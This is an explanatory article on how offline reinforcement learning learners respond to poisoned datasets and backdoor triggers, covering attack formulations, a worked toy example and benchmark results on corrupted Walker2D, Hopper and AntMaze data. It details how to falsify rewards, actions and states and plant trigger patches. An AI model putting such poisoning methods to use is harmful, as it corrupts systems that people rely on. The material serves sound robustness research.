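# Robustness of offline reinforcement learning to data poisoning and backdoor attacks

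## What is offline reinforcement learning, and how can its data be poisoned?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, without taking any actions during training. The dataset is the algorithm's only source of information, so anyone who can edit it can influence the learned behaviour. Doing this deliberately is called data poisoning. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that changes the trained system's behaviour only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in what the system observes.

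Training algorithms, or learners, react to bad data very differently, mostly because they use different parts of it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest learner, copies the recorded actions and doesn't use the rewards, so false rewards do it no harm. Yet Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, gave it a reliable hidden trigger by altering about 2.3 per cent of a dataset. How learners rank in robustness therefore depends on which part of the data is altered and on whether the harm needs a trigger.

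### States, actions and values

*Walker2D*, a simulated robot in the Farama Foundation's open-source reinforcement learning software, is a common test problem that illustrates the basic terms. The robot has a torso and two legs, and must walk forwards without falling over. Its *state* is a list of 17 numbers for the torso's height and lean, the joint angles, and various speeds. An *action* is a list of six torques, one for each hinge in the legs, and the controller picks a new list every 0.008 seconds. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number equal to one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for applying torque. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the robot falls.

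A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Each *record* in the dataset holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose those actions, such as a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier, half-trained program.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. During training, most learners give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. When researchers test a finished policy, they usually report the undiscounted sum (γ = 1).

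Two functions predict returns. V(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gives the relation between them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. A learner with a good estimate of Q can simply take the action with the highest Q. The reward and the next state both appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so a false entry in either field distorts the estimate for that record. V(s′) depends on later records, so an error in one of them also distorts the estimates for earlier states.

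### Learning without trying

Ordinary reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and in many settings the errors are too harmful or expensive. In health care, an example from Levine and colleagues, it would be unacceptable to try a half-trained policy on patients, but treatment histories already exist, with physicians' choices as the actions. A dialogue system would have to practise on real people. A robot can practise safely enough, but a cooking robot that learned each new dish from scratch would waste the data from earlier dishes.

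To do better than the behaviour policy, a learned policy must sometimes act differently, so the learner has to estimate what would happen after actions that the data barely contain. It extrapolates from the data, usually with a neural network, and the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tends to correct such errors, because when the network overrates an action, the agent tries it, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error remains.

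Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained pairs of identically designed networks, one active and one passive, on Atari games. Both received the same data in the same order, but only the active network chose the moves that produced the data. The passive network generally failed to learn, even though the active one learned from the same data. Across 57 games, the two networks rated different moves as best in more than 75 per cent of states on average. In a stricter version of the experiment, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained active one, and its play still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games.

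Imitation learning has a similar problem. Suppose a learner copies a perfect expert and errs with probability ε in states like those in the data. One mistake puts the robot in a posture that the dataset does not contain, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues cite a result that the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, compared with Hε for a learner that can collect new data in the states its own policy reaches. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, that is 100 mistakes compared with 0.1.

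Nobody had tampered with the data in any of these cases. In poisoning, an attacker adds errors chosen for their effect. If the attacker inserts records in which Walker2D throws itself backwards and receives a large reward, an online learner will try the move, fall over and stop doing it. An offline learner that trains on these false rewards may still make the move once it is deployed.

### What the attacker can change, and to what end

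An attacker can alter any of the four fields. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong et al., 2023) tested learners against changes to each one. In the walking task, a false reward makes a stumble look like a success. A false action attributes the outcome to torques the robot never applied, and a false state misreports its posture. Changing the next state, which researchers call dynamics corruption, makes an action appear to lead to a state it did not produce. The same state normally appears twice in a dataset, as the next state of one record and the state of the following record, and an attacker can change only one copy.

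Some corruption is accidental, such as sensor noise. Yang and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for training chatbots may give harmful ones high marks, by mistake or on purpose. Deliberate corruption can also take only fairly ordinary access. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who publishes or maintains a dataset and never sees the training. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a legitimate contributor who uploads some episodes to a shared collection. Sharing has become easy. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that hosts 338 datasets and lets users publish their own with one command.

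Studies differ in what the attacker knows, which affects how to interpret their results. At one extreme, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the attacker the whole dataset and full knowledge of the learner. Kalra and colleagues' attacker can edit the whole dataset but has no access to the internals of the trained policy. Wang and colleagues' contributor does not know the learner either. An attack designed without that knowledge has to work on whatever learner the victim uses. Its failure against one learner is weak evidence that the learner is safe, because an attacker who knew the learner might well do better.

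The simplest aim is to lower performance everywhere, so that the robot walks badly. A victim who tests the policy before using it will probably notice. A more specific aim is to make the learner adopt a particular policy, such as one that steers a vehicle to the wrong destination. A backdoored policy must perform normally in ordinary states but misbehave in triggered ones. The trigger can be as small as a red patch of three by three pixels in the corner of a camera image.

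Poisoning differs from a better-known attack that disturbs the observations of an agent with a sound policy. Ma and colleagues use the video game Pong to explain the difference. By changing some pixels, the attacker makes the agent perceive state s′ instead of s, so the agent plays π(s′), the wrong move for the real situation. The policy π stays the same. Poisoning happens before or during training and changes π. Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment, since the attacker edits the data first and later shows the trigger to the deployed agent. Robustness to disturbed observations therefore does not establish robustness to poisoned data.

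### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Attacks on the training data of classifiers were already familiar when Ma and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 to batch reinforcement learning, an older name for the offline kind. Their victim works in two steps. It estimates from the data how states follow one another and what each action pays, and then computes the best policy for the estimated world. The attacker may change only the rewards, from the original list r⁰ to a new list r, and solves this problem:

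minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to the target policy being the only optimal policy in the world that the learner estimates from the altered data.

The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B, and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attacker wants the learner to always move, and to value moving over staying by a margin of 1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this is to swap them in all four records. Moving is then worth 10 and staying 9, so the learner chooses to move.

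Ma and colleagues proved that for a learner of this type with finitely many states and actions, such an attack exists for every target policy. This is because every table of Q values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards, so an attacker can choose Q values that favour the target policy and work back to the rewards that produce them. How much the rewards must change depends on Δ, the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative on clean data, plus the desired margin. If the attacker keeps the largest single change as small as possible, that change lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. In the two-state example, Δ is 2, the limits are 0.1 and 1.9, and the actual change is 1.

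Very small changes to the rewards can be enough for an attack to succeed. In a simulation of a vehicle under a classical control method, the learner had 400 records. Changes to the rewards with a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, sent the vehicle to a destination the attacker chose.

The proof assumes that every action appears at least once in every state, which no dataset for a robot with continuous joint angles comes close to satisfying. The victim also uses its estimates without allowing for their uncertainty, whereas many later learners are designed to avoid actions with little support in the data. An attack that changes only rewards has no effect on behaviour cloning, which does not use them. Still, the result shows that correct states, actions and next states do not protect a learner that relies on the recorded rewards.

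In 2022, Gong and colleagues planted backdoors in modern deep reinforcement learning agents by poisoning their training datasets. They describe this as the first work on either poisoning or backdoors in offline reinforcement learning. It does seem to be the first on backdoors, but the earlier attack on batch learners had already used poisoning.

### Datasets and measures

Gong and colleagues took their data from D4RL, a collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built so that researchers could compare offline learners on the same tasks. Its walking and hopping tasks come in several grades, which differ in who produced the data. For Walker2D the three most relevant here are:

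| Dataset | Source of the actions | Records | Records altered at a 5% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | one policy, from a training run that stopped early | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| medium-replay | every policy in a training run, up to the medium level | 100,930 | about 5,000 |
| medium-expert | half a partly trained policy, half an expert | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The poisoning rate is the share of records that the attacker has altered. The grades also differ in *coverage*, meaning how well the data contain the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Medium data come from a single policy, so their coverage is narrow. Medium-replay data include the agent's poor attempts from early training, so they show the results of many more actions, though with far fewer records.

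D4RL is still the default benchmark, according to Younis and colleagues, who have regenerated many of its tasks because the original software is no longer maintained. They also offer new walking datasets, but scores on these are not directly comparable with D4RL scores. Their Walker2D expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 represents better walking on the new dataset than on the old one.

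Such scores are *normalised*, because raw returns mean little across tasks:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

D4RL normalizes returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In its Walker2D task, the expert's return is 4592.3, of which at most 1,000 can come from staying upright, and the random policy's return is close to zero. A raw return of 2717.0 therefore becomes a score of 59.1.

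For corruption without a trigger, the natural measure of damage is the percentage drop from the score the same learner reaches on clean data. A fall from 80 to 60, for example, is a drop of 25 per cent. The score itself should be reported too, because a weak learner can have a small drop and still produce a worse policy. A learner that falls from 30 to 29 has lost very little, but its policy is still much worse than one that scores 60.

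Evaluating a backdoor requires measuring the poisoned policy's return both without the trigger and with it. The return without the trigger shows whether the attack would pass unnoticed. Wang and colleagues express the damage as the difference between the two returns, divided by the return without the trigger. This percentage can also mislead. If a policy earns 3,000 normally and 1,200 under the trigger, the drop is 60 per cent. If clumsy poisoning had cut the normal return to 2,000, the drop would be only 40 per cent, although the triggered robot walks just as badly. For this reason they also report the absolute difference. Gong and colleagues subtract the return of a deliberately bad policy before dividing, so a fall from 3,331 to 1,486 in their hopping task counts as 59.9 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent under Wang and colleagues' formula. Percentages from different papers are therefore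 only roughly comparable. *CS-GBA* (2026) reports the average return under the trigger, where lower means a stronger attack, and compares an attack at a 5 per cent poisoning rate with one at 10 per cent.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered observations at which the policy takes the action the attacker wanted. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) pairs it with the return without the trigger, as did earlier work on backdoors in reinforcement learning. The rate suits attacks with a definite target action, and it should be compared with a baseline. In the driving task of Kalra and colleagues, for example, the target action was to accelerate, and the rate was already 30.8 per cent without a patch. A high success rate also need not mean much damage, since accelerating can take the car off the track in a sharp bend but is harmless on a straight road.

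## What does each learner take from the data?

An offline learner trains its neural networks by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the networks fit the records. A false entry can influence the policy only if its field is used in the loss or in preparing the data. The formulas therefore show which false entries can affect each learner and how, but experiments are needed to measure the damage in practice.

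### Behaviour cloning

For continuous actions such as torques, *Expert or not?* (2025) gives the simplest loss for behaviour cloning (BC):

E[(π(s) − a)²]

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, a is the recorded action, and E is the average over the records. If the policy outputs probabilities instead, BC maximises E[log π(a | s)], where π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action.

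With squared error, the best fit in each state is the average recorded action. If the true torque is 0.5 and an attacker changes it to −1 in a tenth of the state's records, the output falls to 0.35. If the policy outputs action probabilities instead, the best fit matches the recorded action frequencies. Neither loss uses the reward or the next state, so false entries in those fields do not change the policy.

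However, BC copies bad actions along with good ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compares learners on clean D4RL data. On the hopping task with medium-replay data, which include many failed early attempts, BC has a normalised score of 18.1, while IQL reaches 94.7 and CQL 95.0. A variant of BC that copies only the tenth of the episodes with the highest returns scores 75.9. This variant uses the rewards to choose episodes, so unlike ordinary BC, it is vulnerable to false rewards.

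### Value maximisation and its weak point

To prefer good actions, a learner needs estimates of their value. Plain Q-learning, the basic form of value maximisation, trains Q with this loss:

E[(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²]

Training moves Q(s, a) towards the *target*, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The reward r and the state s′ come from the record, but a′ is the action with the highest current Q-value, and it may not appear anywhere in the data. For continuous actions, a policy network trained to favour actions with high Q chooses a′ instead.

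In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained a standard learner of this type on a million records from an expert at the hopping task. The learner soon replaced the expert's actions with others whose value it overestimated, and its value estimates diverged. The learners below restrict value maximisation in different ways to prevent this.

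### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training of Q. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Σ p(a | s) · Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Both sums run over the possible actions in state s. p(a | s) is the share of the records in that state that contain action a, and y = r + γQ(s′, a′) is the target, where the policy supplies a′. α sets the strength of the penalty.

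The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values 1 and 2 it equals 2.31, and for values 1 and 10 it equals 10.0001. Reducing it pushes down the actions with the highest values, whether or not the data contain them. The subtracted term pushes recorded actions back up in proportion to their frequency. In a table-based learner, which stores a separate number for every pair of state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

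Q(s, a) = y − α · (q(a | s) / p(a | s) − 1)

where y is now the average target for that action and q(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a) is the action's share of the exponentiated values. An action whose share q is three times its recorded share p loses 2α. An action with q below p gains up to α, so CQL can overestimate common actions. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average over the policy's actions. With a large enough α, that average estimate doesn't exceed the policy's true value. The proof assumes that the recorded rewards and next states come from the real task. If an attacker has falsified them, the bound can at best hold for the falsified task.

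The software cannot sum over every possible torque, so it samples actions. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes the original version, which draws 10 actions from the policy at s, 10 from the policy at s′ and 10 uniformly at random. The next state therefore has a small effect on the penalty, in addition to its main effect on the target. CQL then trains the policy to choose actions with high Q, with a bonus for randomness and no imitation term. In continuous tasks the software also adjusts α during training, so the strength of the penalty depends on the data.

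### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates Q only at recorded pairs of state and action. Kostrikov and colleagues train three networks. The loss for V is

E[L(Q(s, a) − V(s))], with L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, a squared error therefore gets weight 0.7 if the recorded action is worth more than V(s), and 0.3 if it is worth less. This lopsided squared error is the *expectile loss*. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

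E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

The policy then maximises

E[exp(β · A(s, a)) · log π(a | s)], with A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The *advantage* A(s, a) measures how far the recorded action's estimated value exceeds V(s). The number β sets how strongly the exponential weights favour high advantages, and β = 0 makes all the weights equal, which gives BC. For the D4RL walking and hopping tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues use τ = 0.7 and β = 3. They cap the weights at 100, so no record can count more than a hundred times as much as one with an advantage of zero.

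Kostrikov and colleagues separate V from Q so that a lucky outcome does not make an action look good. They use the lopsided loss to compare actions and the ordinary loss to average over the next states that may follow the same action. False next states enter that average and are diluted only where the data also contains genuine records of similar actions. If a false s′ appears nowhere else in the data, V(s′) is an extrapolation, even though IQL never evaluates an unrecorded action.

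In a small maze experiment, the dataset contained one optimal episode and 99 episodes of random actions. With τ = 0.95, IQL learned values close to the optimal ones because it can build on rare good actions. The same ability may let an attacker redirect IQL with a small number of falsely rewarded episodes.

IQL also learns its values without using its policy. In CQL, the policy chooses the next action a′ used to compute the targets, so if an action's value is overestimated, the policy can come to favor that action and raise the targets for earlier states. In IQL, errors in V(s′) still spread to earlier states, but the policy does not add to them.

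### Mixtures, ensembles and sequence models

TD3+BC combines value maximisation with imitation directly. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take TD3, a learner designed for online training, and change its policy objective to

maximise E[λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

The second term is the BC loss. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q, which keeps the two terms in balance whatever the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the balance unchanged, but false rewards on selected records can still change which actions have a high Q. The Q values come from ordinary targets, which *SelfBC* (2024) writes as r plus γ times the lower of two networks' estimates of Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action plus a little noise.

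Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ; Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) limits which actions the learner can choose. It trains a generative network to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. BCQ draws n candidates from this network, adjusts each within a small range and takes the one with the highest Q-value. It reduces to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches plain Q-learning as the number of candidates and the range of adjustment grow.

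Ensemble methods train many Q-networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of missing data. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses the lowest of N estimates, both in the targets and when training the policy. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, this is like subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. The paper estimates this multiple at about 1.6 for 10 networks and 3.0 for 500. The simple version of the method needed up to 500 networks on the hopping data. The final version, EDAC, needed fewer than 50 because an extra loss term makes the networks respond differently to small changes in the action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, explains that taking the minimum is meant to limit the spread of overestimates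 from actions outside the data.

All the networks in EDAC share one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared targets can produce estimates that are too high, as happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems. Their method, MSG, gives each network its own target and trains the policy on the mean of the estimates minus their standard deviation.

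The Decision Transformer is a sequence model with no value function. Its inputs are the states, the previous actions and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). It learns to predict the recorded action from these inputs. At deployment, the user asks for a high return, and the model outputs actions that accompanied high returns in the data. One false reward changes the return-to-go at that step and at every earlier step of the episode.

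### Where each field enters

| Learner | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Input to policy | Imitation target | Not used | Not used |
| IQL | Input to V, Q and policy | Input to Q; imitation target | In target for Q, and so in the imitation weights | In target for Q, through V(s′) |
| CQL | Input to Q and policy | Input to Q; penalty raises its value | In target for Q | In target for Q, with the policy's action; small role in penalty |
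| TD3+BC | Input to Q and policy | Input to Q; imitation target | In target for Q | In target for Q, with the policy's action |
| BCQ | Input to generator and Q | Input to Q; generator's imitation target | In target for Q | In target for Q, with generated actions |
| EDAC | Input to Q and policy | Input to Q and to the diversity term | In one target shared by all Q-networks | In the shared target, with the policy's action |
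| MSG | Input to Q and policy | Input to Q | In a separate target for each Q-network | In the separate targets, with the policy's action |
| Decision Transformer | Input to policy | Imitation target; input at later steps | Input, as part of the return-to-go | Not used, except as the state of the following record |

The effect of a false action depends on the learner. If the learner imitates actions in the dataset, its policy learns to copy the false one. CQL, EDAC and MSG credit the reward and next state to an action that did not cause them. CQL's penalty also raises the value of the false action because the dataset contains it.

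False values in the data can also affect preprocessing, before training starts. Fujimoto and Gu normalize each number in the state by its mean and standard deviation over the dataset, so extreme false states change the inputs for every record. Kostrikov and colleagues divide the rewards in the walking and hopping tasks by the difference between the best and worst episode returns. An attacker who greatly inflates one episode's return would therefore shrink all the other rewards and move most of IQL's imitation weights closer to 1, the weight BC gives every action.

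### One state, two actions

This example is the author's own, not a published experiment. A dataset describes a task with one state and one step. Action A appears 90 times with reward 1, and action B appears 10 times with reward 0. The attacker changes B's reward to 2 in all 10 records. Each learner is table-based, and CQL chooses the action with the highest Q.

| Learner | Chooses B on clean data | Chooses B after the change |
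|---|---|---|
| BC | 10% | 10% |
| Plain Q-learning | Never | Always |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 1 | 4% | 23% |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 3 | Under 1% | 69% |
| CQL, α = 1 | Never | Never |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | Never | Always |

BC copies the frequencies in both cases. Plain Q-learning compares Q(A) = 1 with Q(B) = 2 and takes B.

For IQL, V balances the two actions and is the solution of 0.9 × 0.3 × (V − 1) = 0.1 × 0.7 × (2 − V), which gives V ≈ 1.21. The advantages are then −0.21 for A and 0.79 for B. With β = 3, the weights are 0.54 and 10.8, so the 90 records of A have a total weight of about 49 and the 10 records of B about 108, or 69 per cent of the total. With β = 1, the weights are 0.81 and 2.21, and B gets 23 per cent. The β = 3 setting, which is best on clean data, loses the most here. Its average true reward falls from above 0.99 to 0.31, while BC stays at 0.9.

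CQL's choice between A and B depends on α. At α = 1, the penalty lowers B's value to 0.23 and raises A's to 1.20, because B is rare but has a high value. At α = 0.1, B's value is 1.49 and A's is 1.06. The choice switches from B to A as α rises past about 0.225. Even at α = 1, CQL chooses B if the false reward exceeds about 5.4.

In the same example, every network in a table-based ensemble fits the recorded reward of 2, so the networks agree about B and there is no disagreement penalty to subtract. EDAC and MSG therefore choose B. BCQ with 10 candidates chooses B whenever at least one candidate is B, which happens 65 per cent of the time. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 2 always chooses B.

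False actions can reverse the order. Suppose the attacker leaves the rewards alone and relabels 50 of the 90 A records as B. BC then chooses B 60 per cent of the time. Plain Q-learning still chooses A, because Q(A) is 1 and B's average recorded reward is 50/60 ≈ 0.83. IQL with β = 3 chooses B 48 per cent of the time. CQL chooses A at α = 0.1 and B at α = 1, the opposite of its choices under false rewards, because the penalty favours the more common action, which is now B.

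### A state found only in poisoned records

A backdoor adds a state that the clean data do not contain. Suppose the attacker inserts records of a triggered state, which is the original state with a small patch added, and gives them all action B. Tabular BC, IQL and CQL then all choose B in that state, whatever reward the attacker assigns.

BC learns B because every recorded action is B. In IQL, V equals Q(B) because the data contain no other action. The advantage is therefore zero and the weight is 1, so the policy imitates B whatever the reward.

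CQL reaches the same choice through its penalty. No record contains action A in this state, so no squared-error term counters the log-sum-exp term, which keeps pushing Q(A) down. Q(B) settles near its recorded reward, and Q(A) eventually falls below it, even if that reward is very low. The pessimism that protects the learner from unrecorded actions therefore makes it reject the correct action here.

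Plain Q-learning, the least cautious of these learners, is the only one whose choice depends on the reward. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when values are stored in a table, an unrecorded action keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, plain Q-learning chooses B when the attacker writes a positive reward and A when the reward is negative.

A neural network generalizes across similar states instead of storing each one separately. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that its estimate for a state-action pair missing from the data depends on the amount of similar data. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks, a matrix of similarities between pairs determines how the recorded rewards affect estimates for pairs outside the data. A triggered state differs from a clean one by only a few pixels, so the 90 clean records of A also support A in the triggered state, which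 works against the backdoor.

In BC, for example, a network that has learned the clean frequencies gives A odds of nine to one over B. If the patch's effect adds to the log-odds, it has to shift them by more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2 toward B before B becomes more likely. Training on poisoned records increases this shift, and clean records don't counteract it because none contains the patch.

Generalisation also makes the reward matter again for IQL. In an extreme case, where V in the triggered state keeps its clean value of 0.95 while Q fits the poisoned records, a poisoned record with reward 0 has weight 0.06 at β = 3, and one with reward 2 has weight 23. For CQL, the clean records of A counteract the penalty on its value. The outcome depends on how visible the trigger is, how many records contain it and how the network generalises, so it has to be tested by experiment. Kalra and colleagues' backdoor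 shows that the poisoned records can outweigh the clean ones, at least for BC.

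## Which learners keep their performance when records are corrupted?

Later studies of corrupted offline data mostly build on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in 2023. It covers three simulated robots: Walker2D, the one-legged Hopper, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The main results all use medium-replay data. In each experiment, the researchers altered one field in 30 per cent of the records, without adding a backdoor trigger. They then trained a learner on the result for three million steps and tested the policy in the original task. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

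Random corruption added noise to every number in a state, action or next state, up to one standard deviation of that number in either direction. It replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, a wide range given that an expert at Walker2D earns about 4.6 points per step. The range was made this wide because the learners tended to tolerate smaller errors.

The adversarial corruption used Q-networks from EDAC, one of the ensemble methods, trained on clean data to find the false state, action or next state with the lowest estimated value within the same limits. For rewards, it only reversed the sign. In both cases, the records were picked at random.

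| Learner | Score, random | Drop, random | Score, adversarial | Drop, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |

The scores are averages over the three robots and four fields. BC loses the least, but its score on clean data is only about 23.8. IQL loses almost a third of its score under random corruption but still scores nearly twice as high as BC. The two ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, lose more than 60 per cent of their scores in both cases.

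### Damage by field

These averages hide large differences between fields. The next table gives each field's mean score over the three robots, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results. Scores for random corruption are before the slash, and scores for adversarial corruption are after it.

| Learner | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
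| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| MSG | 2.1 / 6.7 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 |

BC scores the same in all four reward and next-state results because it uses neither field. Random noise in the actions doesn't hurt it either, because the noise is as likely to raise a torque as to lower it and so mostly averages out. Adversarial changes all shift the actions towards ones to which EDAC assigns low values, so they don't cancel, and BC's score falls by half, from 23.8 to 11.6. The 13.4 per cent in the first table looks much better only because it averages this loss with the results for two fields that cannot affect BC.

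EDAC has the most uneven results. With random noise in the actions, it scores 100.8 on Hopper and 83.2 on Walker2D, the best of the five learners on both. But with noise in the states or next states, its average is about 1, hardly better than a random policy. On Walker2D, EDAC and MSG were highly sensitive even when Yang and colleagues corrupted the states, rewards or next states in 10 per cent of the records, rather than 30 per cent.

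The term "adversarial" is misleading for rewards because reversing a reward's sign can change it less than replacing it with a random value. Reversal changes a typical expert reward by about 9 points, while a random replacement can be off by more than 30. EDAC therefore scores much higher with reversed rewards (39.6) than with random ones (15.2), though IQL scores almost the same with either.

Corrupted next states do the most damage to the learners that use them. On Hopper, when this field is randomly corrupted, IQL scores 1.3 and CQL and EDAC each score 0.8, compared with 19.5 for BC. BC also has the highest average score of the five learners when this field is corrupted.

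Yang and colleagues credit IQL's success mainly to its imitation step, but their results for SQL, another weighted-imitation learner, show that weighted imitation doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption in every field of the records. With random next states, SQL averages 25.0, slightly better than BC. With random noise in the states, it averages only 3.3, about a tenth of IQL's score.

CQL scores 48.3 with adversarial states and only 23.7 with random ones, although adversarial corruption is meant to do more harm. One reason may be that the researchers computed the adversarial changes with EDAC's value functions, and a state that EDAC rates poorly need not mislead CQL. But this would not explain why EDAC also does better with the adversarial states. The search lowers the estimated value of one record at a time, which is not the same as lowering the performance of the policy a learner gets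 from the whole dataset. An attacker who targeted the final policy directly could probably do more damage, so these scores are not worst cases for any of the learners.

### Other data and stronger corruption

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison under several other conditions:

| Test | BC | IQL | CQL | EDAC | MSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, random (main test) | 23.7 | 43.6 | 35.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
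| Medium-expert, random | 69.3 | 81.5 | 64.2 | 19.4 | 7.6 |
| Double scale, random | 16.8 | 46.6 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| Double scale, adversarial | 13.9 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| AntMaze, random | 0.0 | 19.4 | 5.2 | 0.0 | not tested |

On medium-expert data, where half the records come from an expert, BC overtakes CQL. IQL remains ahead on average, but it is now weakest against false states instead of false next states. It averages 55.1 with false states, below BC's 70.2, and 83.5 with false next states, up from 18.6 on medium-replay data. The common description of IQL as robust to everything except dynamics corruption therefore fits the medium-replay results but not the medium-expert ones.

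The double-scale tests allow changes twice as large and cover only Walker2D and Hopper. Under random corruption, IQL scores more than twice as much as CQL. Under adversarial corruption, CQL scores 23.6 to IQL's 20.8, mainly because with false states it scores 63.3 on Walker2D and 52.6 on Hopper, compared with 47.0 and 44.3 for IQL. This lead is too small to mean much, because some of the individual scores have standard deviations of more than 10 points across seeds. BC's result with adversarial actions is clearer, as its score on Walker2D falls to 0.3.

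In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, with a sparse reward. Here the researchers altered 20 per cent of the records and added less noise to states and next states, because the learners were more sensitive to it. Only IQL kept a substantial score. BC scores 0 even when only the rewards are corrupted. BC does not use rewards, so it must fail on clean data too, and a percentage drop would be meaningless for it.

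IQL tolerates false rewards in the walking and hopping tasks, where it averages 59.1 with random rewards, but not in the mazes, where it averages only 5.6 with false rewards. With false actions, it still averages 49.0 in the mazes. This is probably because genuine rewards are so rare in a maze that the false ones overwhelm them, whereas a walking robot receives an informative reward at every step.

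The version of IQL in these tests also differs from the original software. The original policy outputs a distribution over actions, but Yang and colleagues used one that outputs a single action because the original generally did worse on corrupted data. Someone who runs the standard software may therefore see lower scores.

### Repeat tests

Xu and Chen (2025) closely reproduced part of the IQL result in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They reran plain IQL on the same three tasks, using three seeds and software based on the earlier study's. With random noise in the states, IQL averaged 34.7, close to the earlier 33.5.

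They also corrupted states, actions and rewards together, choosing the records for each field independently. IQL averaged 34.2 with random corruption, almost the same as with false states alone. With adversarial corruption, it averaged 13.8, compared with 31.1 for false states alone. Testing one field at a time can therefore greatly understate the damage from an attacker who alters several.

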